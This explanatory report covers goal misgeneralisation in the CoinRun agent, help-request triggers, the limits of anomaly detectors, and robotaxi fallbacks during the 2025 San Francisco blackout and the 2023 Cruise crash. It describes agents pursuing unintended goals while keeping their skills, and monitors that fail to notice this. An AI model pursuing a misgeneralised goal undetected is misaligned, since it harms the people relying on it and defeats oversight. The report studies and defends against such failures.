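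This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It is usually harder to notice than a capability failure, in which the agent can no longer cope and might fall into a gap or get stuck.

Unlike Alice's reward, the reward in CoinRun was correct. The problem was the training levels, where "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always led to the same place. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves generally that training consistent with two substantially different goals can produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new situations. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from February 2026, gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is in the way, the robot's training gives it no information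 about whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

Moving the coin during training solves the problem in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) cites an earlier finding that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels prevented the failure. But its own experiments, in similar games, show that agents trained on randomly drawn levels can still learn the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. Methods that choose which levels to train on were generally more robust, though some still failed.

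These are good remedies once somebody has thought of moving the coin. Before that, designers would need a way to predict which goal an agent had learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made some progress on this with 108 agents trained to find objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 different pairs of objects, with one pair in each maze.

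The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. A simple model of the training process could predict much of this behaviour. Such a model might help designers anticipate some wrong goals, but they would first have to decide which features to include, and this experiment had only a few shapes and colours.

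### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried a more general safeguard in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. Then they put the first agent in the random-coin levels, where it could ask the expert to choose its next action. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

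The agent chooses its actions from a list of probabilities, so the simplest triggers measure how confident those probabilities look. Trinh and colleagues tested five:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the raw score, or logit, behind that action, before the agent converts its scores into probabilities
- the probability of the action the agent actually picked
- the logit of that action
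- the entropy of the whole list, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly.

The first four trigger a request when they are too low, and entropy triggers one when it is too high. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than it had been in 80% of ordinary steps.

All five triggers improved the agent's score, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin. The agent can still go back in CoinRun, but if reaching the wall had been harmful, most of these requests would have come too late.

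A threshold that would make the agent ask in 20% of ordinary steps made it ask in almost 20% of steps in the new levels, and the same was true at other thresholds. The agent's overall confidence had therefore hardly changed, and an engineer who watched only the rate of requests would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD). It trains a neural network to map normal examples into as small a sphere as possible. The detector rates a new example as more anomalous the farther it falls from the sphere's centre. One version used the game's images, and the other used the agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network.

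The detector that used internal features clearly outperformed the confidence triggers, but the one that used images barely outperformed them. The coin occupies few pixels, so a change in its position may be lost among much larger differences in the backgrounds, ground and monsters. Even the better detector did not tend to trigger requests for help when the coin appeared.

An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the confidence triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD at equal rates of asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. If each trigger had been compared only with an agent that never asked, all of them would have looked successful.

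### Whether the agent notices the coin at all

To find out how good the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels. At each step, a controller chose whether the original agent or the expert would act. Designers could not use this method against an unforeseen failure, because it requires training on the failure itself. But both controllers did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone, so the other methods had plenty of room for improvement.

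One controller received the game's images, and the other received only the original agent's internal features. The image controller called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call the expert near ledges, which is sensible for a controller that cannot detect the coin, because the coin was often on a ledge.

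Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn full reward by going right, so it did not need to track the coin separately. If the features do not represent the coin, no trigger that relies only on them could detect that the coin has moved.

The evidence is indirect. The controller might have relied on ledges because they were easier to use, even if it had some information about the coin. Training a simple classifier to locate the coin from the internal features would be a more direct test. Still, the explanation fits the other results, including the late requests and the almost unchanged confidence.

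It also helps explain why caution worked better with lava. The robot had a lava feature in only one of the four versions, but in the successful versions it had some measurement that changed when it met lava. Its results became much worse when a classifier reduced every square to dirt, grass or target. The CoinRun agent may have lost information about the coin in a similar way, because its training kept only what was useful for earning reward.

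The robot also had an advantage when its two sensors disagreed, because it looked for a target that satisfied both of the goals consistent with its training. The coin and the right-hand end are a similar pair, since they always occurred together in training and were separated afterwards. But ordinary reinforcement learning gave the CoinRun agent a single policy, with no record of the other goals its training would have supported. The agent could have little uncertainty about how to reach the wall without ever checking whether the wall was the right goal.

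### A later result that looks different

Plaut describes a follow-up study, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (2026), by Czempin, Trinh and others. This time the expert took over for the rest of the level after the first request. The study also added an ensemble, which trains several models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Neither the ensemble nor support vector data description did better than asking for help at random.

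Two simple methods did best. One was the first trigger listed above, a confidence threshold on the most likely action. The other, which the researchers called the Heuristic, asked with a fixed probability at every step and did slightly better.

The two studies used different random baselines, which is why this result seems to contradict the 2024 study, where confidence triggers did worse than random asking. In the 2026 study, the random method decided at the start of each level whether to call the expert. The Heuristic is much closer to the random method from 2024. So both studies found that asking at random moments during a level worked at least as well as any usable trigger they tested.

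The Heuristic does well because it is sensitive to time. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked within t steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. With q at 0.2%, that is about 18% after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000. An agent that quickly collects the coin will probably never ask, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. In effect, the Heuristic responds to a lack of success, whatever the cause, much like the safeguards in nuclear plants that are triggered by effects rather than causes.

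Plaut notes that this works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version where reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. The gains were also moderate, with average scores ranging from roughly 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin was still worth 10, even the lowest average means the agent collected it in about four levels out of five, presumably because it often lay in the agent's path.

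### Other games and language models

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing 23 methods in 19 environments that included simple mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking was again hard to beat, outperforming more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. CoinRun was one of the games, but its new levels differed in difficulty, so the result does not show whether any method would detect a moved coin.

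Danesh and colleagues also tried to choose thresholds without seeing the new situations. They trained a deliberately weak agent on the familiar tasks and had it ask the fully trained agent for help. They then used the thresholds that worked best in this setup for the real test. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. Tuning them still requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform in the new environment, which designers would not have for a complete surprise.

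Danesh and colleagues also trained controllers on the test environments themselves. In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action scores, so the weakness that Trinh and colleagues found is not limited to the case of the moved coin. An agent that has learned only to do a task by itself may not develop signals useful for deciding when to ask for help.

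Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its answer helped predict whether the answer was correct. This held even for chat models, whose probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the probabilities were more predictive for more capable models. But a model with the wrong goal could be highly confident and score well on such questions.

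In another experiment that Plaut describes, 12 language models worked on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Each model did every task three times: once with no mention of quitting, once with a short note that it could quit, and once with instructions to quit if it could not rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, while the short note raised safety by 0.17. The experiment had no comparison prompt that only told the models to be careful, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement in safety.

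Developers can also train language models to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded models for asking a human when they needed to and not otherwise. Models trained only on database queries also became better at asking for help with software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill. But developers can only train it with tasks where they can check whether a question was necessary, and in CoinRun nobody could have checked that until they knew the coin might move.

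## Anomaly detectors tested on failures that look normal

An anomaly detector can flag only failures that change its anomaly score, and moving the coin in CoinRun barely changed it. Other researchers have studied how general this problem is, some by proving what a detector can and cannot learn from normal data, and others by building test sets of failures in which every sensor reading looks ordinary.

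### From an input to an alarm

Anomaly detectors for image classifiers usually calculate their scores from the network's internal features or its outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes a common example of each.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. For each class c, engineers calculate the average feature list μ_c over the training images. They also calculate a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for an input with features h is

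min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 5. An input 5 units from the average scores 25 if the difference is in the steadier feature, but only 1 if it is in the other.

The maximum softmax probability method uses a classifier's outputs to compute an anomaly score. It takes the highest class probability as the classifier's confidence and subtracts it from 1. If the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for truck, the anomaly score is 0.10. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would give a score of 0.60.

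To compare detectors without choosing an alarm threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random novel input higher than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Setting a threshold from unlabelled failures

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) provides Dietterich's partial workaround for the lack of labelled failures. Its example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. The biologists have a clean collection of known species and a new, unlabelled sample that also contains some unknown species. They may be able to estimate from experience α, the proportion of the new sample that belongs to unknown species.

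The formula for recovering the novel items' scores also works for the share of scores above a threshold. Suppose α is 0.1, and 5% of the clean scores and 13% of the mixed scores are above the threshold. Known species make up 90% of the mixed sample, so they account for 4.5 of the 13 percentage points. The other 8.5 points must come from the unknown species, which make up 10% of the sample, so the threshold catches 85% of them. To catch 95%, the biologists would lower the threshold and repeat the calculation. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold that reaches the target, which keeps false alarms as low as possible.

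With limited data, the calculated share can be wrong. Liu and colleagues proved that the true detection rate falls short of the target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the clean and mixed sets each contain more than

½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

items. For a shortfall of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that is about 315,000 items in each set when α is 0.1, and about 35 million when α is 0.01. The method often needs far fewer in practice. In a simulation with 10,000 items in each set and a target of 98%, it caught 97.5% of novel items when α was 0.1 and 93.2% when α was 0.01.

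The guarantee requires the novel items in the mixed sample to come from the same distribution as those that appear later. This requirement suits an insect survey, but Liu and colleagues say it does not suit defending against an attacker, who can change tactics.

An upper bound on α is enough if novel items tend to score higher than normal ones, but a loose bound causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points in tests on six standard datasets, the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 33.6 percentage points.

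If the engineers know α exactly, the guarantee holds even for a useless score. But if normal and novel items have the same distribution of scores, catching 95% of the novel items means flagging 95% of the normal ones too. The false-alarm rates on the six datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending mainly on how well the score separated the two groups. So engineers can use the method to learn how many failures of a recurring kind they are missing, but they still need a score that separates those failures from normal items.

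### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. If the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a network on cats, aeroplanes and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as anomalies with an AUROC of only 0.537.

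To find out how much information the features contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and novel images. A real detector for an unforeseen failure could not be trained this way, because it would have no examples of the failure. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder image sets, so other methods using those features cannot be expected to either.

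Even when the features contained the information, the detector's performance depended on which ones it used. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one kind of novelty made detection worse for others, and engineers could not have chosen them without examples of that novelty.

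Confidence scores can also fail to separate familiar inputs from novel ones, because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and novel ones can look clear. A photograph of several objects may fit several labels, so the classifier's confidence is low even though such photographs were common in training. The AUROC for telling these photographs from novel images was only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, confidence scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average, with thresholds that raised false alarms on 5% of normal ones. A language model classified familiar pairs of sentences with 96.3% accuracy, but its confidence scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

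A system can handle an input badly even when the input is not novel. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built to recognise European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's intended domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the car to learn. The car may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in the training data. A detector that compares inputs with that data could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but the well-represented sign will look normal even if the car never learned it.

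Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- The models in an ensemble become more alike with more normal data, so their disagreement fades even though novel inputs still exist.
- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unusual images improved detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have been able to handle.
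- Adding an "other" class worked only for novelties resembling its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", put bottles and cans in the right class but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models learned more useful features, but slowly. The largest still had more than 5% error that no choice of score could remove.

Modelling the normal data more accurately does not reliably improve detection either. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the normal values flags very low values as readily as very high ones. A model centred far below zero fits the normal data badly but separates novel values from normal ones better, because it assigns lower probabilities to higher values. But designers would have no reason to choose that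 model unless they already knew on which side the novel values would fall.

A detector that misses 60% of novel inputs still catches 40%, which could make it worthwhile as one layer of several. But there is a strong case against relying on it alone, particularly because Li and colleagues found the same weaknesses in both images and text.

### What normal data can and cannot establish

Those experiments tested particular models and scores, so a better algorithm might have avoided some of the failures. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its type of model could achieve as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of normal and novel data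 under consideration.

They proved that this is generally impossible if normal and novel data can overlap. Suppose 10% of normal inputs and 50% of novel ones look exactly alike. If 1% of live inputs are novel, these ambiguous inputs consist of normal ones making up 9.9% of all inputs and novel ones making up 0.5%, so a detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting them all. If half of live inputs are novel, the shares are 5% normal and 25% novel, and the detector should flag them all. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is right. Liu and colleagues' method gets the missing information from the mixed sample and the estimate of α.

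Detection can fail even when normal and novel inputs do not overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an algorithm trained only on normal data cannot tell whether a gap contains novel inputs or normal ones it has yet to see. Fang and colleagues proved that for ordinary fully connected networks, detection in this general non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this is of limited practical help because even a small image has an astronomical number of possible versions. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

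Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by setting no fixed limit on how many examples the algorithm may need. Detection remained unlearnable in the general case where normal and novel data don't overlap, but it is learnable if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as training examples fill in the normal region. They also proved that detection is learnable without such a gap if the distribution of either the normal or the novel data is smooth enough.

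The rule based on τ is much like the distance check that Plaut, Zhu and Russell used to decide when an agent should ask for help, and it depends just as heavily on a good measure of distance.

### Failures in the relations between signals

Some failures change how a system's variables affect one another while leaving each variable in its usual range. For example, if an automated insulin pump normally lowers a patient's blood glucose by 2 units for each unit of insulin, a partly blocked tube might halve that effect. The glucose readings and recorded doses may both look normal for a while, even though glucose now falls by only 1 unit for each recorded unit of insulin.

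Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, reserve the term "unknown unknowns" for situations absent from development and testing in which the system's underlying dynamics change without a shift in the distribution of the data. Papernotes' summary of the paper explains that "without a shift" refers to each variable taken separately. The joint distribution can still change, as it does when the same dose of insulin has a smaller effect. A method that checks variables one at a time therefore misses these failures, but one that considers the variables together may detect them.

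The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Many unforeseen failures push a reading far outside its usual range, and engineers may already know about a failure that keeps every reading within its normal range.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks on this definition. The training data include ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and the test data include both. According to Papernotes, six benchmarks use simulated drones, aircraft and insulin delivery systems. The other two use real recordings, one of blocked tubes in a Medtronic drug-delivery device and one of brain activity during epileptic seizures.

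They also found two practices that had inflated earlier detectors' results. One is point adjustment, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readings belong to one fault, and a detector flags 50 readings at random. On average, 5 of those flags fall inside the fault and 45 outside it. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 10%, and recall, the share of fault readings flagged, is 5%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is about 7%. Point adjustment counts all 100 fault readings as detected, which raises the F1 score to about 82%.

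Point adjustment also hides late detection, since a flag on the last reading of a fault counts as much as a flag on the first. Papernotes reports that this happened on one of the aircraft benchmarks, where the Anomaly Transformer detector flagged the failure too late but still scored well.

The other practice was to tune the alarm threshold on the labeled test data. To show how much the two practices mattered, Banerjee and Gupta wrote an untrained program that calculates simple statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, for each stretch of data and flags large differences. With both practices, it matched or beat the trained detectors.

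Their own detector, SPIE-AD, looks for changes in a system's equations. It assumes that a short set of equations, with a few important terms, describes how the signals change over time. According to Papernotes, it works in these steps:

1. It divides normal data into short stretches and estimates the coefficients of the equations for each one. A neural network then refines the estimates, which helps with noisy recordings.
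2. It measures how similar each list of coefficients is to the others, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
3. It uses a separate part of the normal data to find an interval that should contain the similarity score of, say, 95% of normal stretches.
4. It estimates the coefficients for each new stretch and raises an alarm if their similarity to the normal lists falls outside the interval.

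In the insulin example, the coefficient that links dose to glucose would halve, and the alarm could go off while both readings were still in range. If the fitted equations reproduce the signals closely enough, the interval limits false alarms on normal data, but it does not limit the miss rate, which depends on how much a failure changes the coefficients.

Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD beat the existing detectors on all eight benchmarks without point adjustment or tuning on test data. Papernotes gives these F1 scores for six of them, all without point adjustment:

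| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked drug-delivery tube (real data) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizure (real data) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The best of the existing detectors did quite well on F8Stuck. But nearly all the existing detectors had precision and recall close to zero when they had no labelled anomalies to help set their thresholds, as is normally the case with an unforeseen failure.

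SPIE-AD was much less accurate on real recordings than on simulated ones. If precision and recall were both 70%, the detector would miss three in ten of the readings it should flag, and three in ten of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags would be higher for a failure that was rarer than in the test. The method also needs separate tuning for each application and a system that a few equations can describe, which may include an insulin pump but not a chatbot. Banerjee and Gupta chose benchmarks that fit their definition, so the results support watching for changes in dynamics but provide little evidence about other kinds of surprise.

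*PIA* (2026) describes a related approach for industrial plants. A language model writes programs that check relations between the plant's signals, and the finished programs run without the model. The model wrote relations that were too loose when it had only a description of the plant. Programs it wrote from the signals alone, without their names, detected anomalies nearly as well as programs it wrote from both. The description was still useful because it linked each alarm to named equipment. An operator can trace a false alarm to the relation that caused it and replace that relation if the plant has changed, without retraining the rest.

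### Combining several scores

Combining anomaly scores might catch more failures if each score misses different ones. Li and colleagues added a distance score to a confidence score. This helped some models detect images of textures, but gave no clear advantage on two other sets of novel images. Where the features of normal and novel images overlap, neither score has the information needed to tell them apart, so both fail from a common cause.

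*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) describes SPECTRE-G2, a detector that calculates eight signals, including distances, confidence and disagreement within an ensemble. For small tables of data, it adds another signal that measures how well each variable can be predicted from the rest. It chooses which signals to use by testing them on artificial anomalies, made by extrapolating beyond pairs of training examples or drawing random noise. If the best signal has an AUROC of at least 0.72 on these anomalies, the detector uses that signal alone. Otherwise it averages the best two.

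The detector has many signals available but never uses more than two at once. It also selects them using anomalies that tend to lie outside the normal data, which may be poor guides to failures that look normal.

Compared with 12 other methods, SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC on 11 of 12 types of anomaly. Its AUROC was 0.98 for a new kind of object in a grid world and 0.82 for blurred photographs. It was only 0.54 for photographs with a red tint on half of the classes, and between 0.51 and 0.53 on records used to predict people's incomes, which is barely better than guessing. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies in those records, the detector would also have flagged about 94% or 95% of the normal records.

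The design of the income tests explains much of this. In two of the three, Ray changed whether some people earned more than $50,000 but left the other information about them alone. The detector receives only that other information, so it could not detect the change. Someone could discover such a failure only by later comparing the system's predictions with the real outcomes.

Ray also removed one signal at a time on the synthetic data. The full detector's average AUROC was 0.5975, and no removal lowered it by more than 0.0018. Ray takes this as evidence that the signals complement one another, but it could equally mean that they are redundant or that the detector was not using the removed signal. Using only the best signal reduced the average to 0.5931, so adding a second one helped a little.

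Ray chose all 12 types of anomaly, and at least one of them influenced the design. Ray strengthened part of the training procedure for data with few variables after seeing that it helped with a changed relation between two variables in the synthetic data. That anomaly was also one of the 12 in the final comparison, so that part of the comparison did not test the detector on something unforeseen.

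## Robotaxis that stop or pull over when unsure

A robotaxi that detects trouble is already on the road, where even standing still can be dangerous. It needs a fallback, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over or asking a remote helper what to do. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers from overloaded helpers. Two years earlier, in the same city, a driverless car pulled over without waiting for an answer and dragged a woman along the road.

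### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the event, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

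Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo knew of dark signals from about noon and said they caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM the helpers began to receive far more requests than usual and took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service and started parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

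Over those eleven hours the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two for each car in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In its account of a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

The stops did not all happen at dark signals either. Waymo noted that some cars may have been stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. It also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of them, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a two-minute wait.

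For a single car, the safeguard worked roughly as Waymo intended. The car detected an unusual situation, requested help, and usually carried on. But the designers had not prepared for so many cars requesting help at the same time.

### What the city recorded

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, describes the effects on city services. It reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

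The fire department's records contain three more serious cases:

- At about 2:20 PM the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The ambulance had set out at 5:14 PM.
- Shortly after 5:30 PM another car blocked a unit on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who had called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 PM.

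Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 PM and 8 PM to report stuck cars, which were themselves waiting in a queue. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

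Waymo's account doesn't fully match the city's. A car was already blocking firefighters more than two hours before Waymo's helpers became overloaded, so the surge in requests probably doesn't explain every blocked street. SFMTA acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which would have caused congestion anyway. Its records also leave out some incidents because staff were busy responding to the emergency.

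Workers had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. That is about 4% of the long stops, which matches Waymo's figure. Some of those cars, though, were parked out of the way of traffic.

### Why the waits grew so long

A modest shortage of helpers can produce very long waits. Suppose the cars send 30 requests a minute and the helpers can answer 20. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait 15 minutes, because the helpers need that long to deal with the 300 cars ahead of it. More generally, if requests arrive at a rate λ and the helpers answer them at a lower rate μ, a request sent t minutes into the surge waits

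(λ − μ)t / μ

minutes. These numbers are invented. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car.

At 19 requests a minute, the same helpers would keep up and most waits would be short. A company could therefore use this safeguard through many small outages without seeing any sign of how it would perform in a large one. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 15 a minute after the first half hour, clearing the 300 waiting cars would take another hour. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 PM and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service.

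A company can share a few helpers among many cars only if the cars usually become unsure at different times. The blackout made hundreds of them unsure at once, so the human layer of defence had a common-cause failure. The theorems about agents that ask for help don't cover this problem because they assume a mentor who always answers immediately.

The cars can also make the queue worse. Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. A helper might have to free one car before another could move, so answering requests in the order they arrived could waste time. Smith had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that they could make delays spiral. He also raised the possibility of a blackout that took down wireless communications.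 In that case the cars could not have received any answers, however many helpers were on duty.

### An alert and a marked region

Waymo said its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company said it can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the reason the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests they send.

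In the invented example, an alert after five minutes would come when 50 cars were waiting and a new request would take two and a half minutes to reach a helper. If marking the region then cut requests from 30 a minute to 15, the helpers would clear the backlog in ten minutes. The drawback is that cars would cross more dark intersections without a helper's approval. This is a good trade-off if the helpers nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but a worse one if they often caught mistakes.

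Both changes are tied to dark traffic signals. Flooding, thick smoke or an earthquake could cause a surge of requests about something else, and an alert that counted only questions about signals might not go off. An alert on the length of the whole queue would go off in any of these events, because it would measure the backlog regardless of the cause.

In its filing, Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, while Smith considered the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars obstructing the road, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergency scenarios. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with exercises to test them and stricter requirements for larger fleets. An exercise with several hundred simultaneous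 requests for help could have exposed the shortage of remote assistants even if nobody had predicted a substation fire.

### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but still ran over her.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software was designed to detect a collision and select a response based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put. This time the software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and the car was directed to pull over while the woman was underneath.

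Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. After about a twentieth of a second, it began moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote helpers had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. The woman survived with severe injuries.

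A different safeguard kept the dragging from lasting longer. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software detected the wheel slip, switched to a degraded mode and gradually stopped the car. Without this, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The safeguard responded to the effect on the car's motion, so it worked even though the software never detected that a person was trapped. But the software entered the degraded mode about four seconds after the dragging began, so it could only limit the harm.

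The software misread the crash because it worked out the type of collision from its record of nearby objects just before the impact. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The same poor tracking that had made the car slow to react to her also led it to choose the wrong fallback. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them.

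The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. Each part worked as designed, so a failure mode and effects analysis could easily have missed the problem. Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used phrases such as "insane hypothetical".

Yet the designers could have reduced the danger without imagining this sequence of events. Koopman notes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a more conservative driver would already have been going more slowly when she re-entered the lane. The car would also have avoided her completely if it had braked at that moment, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

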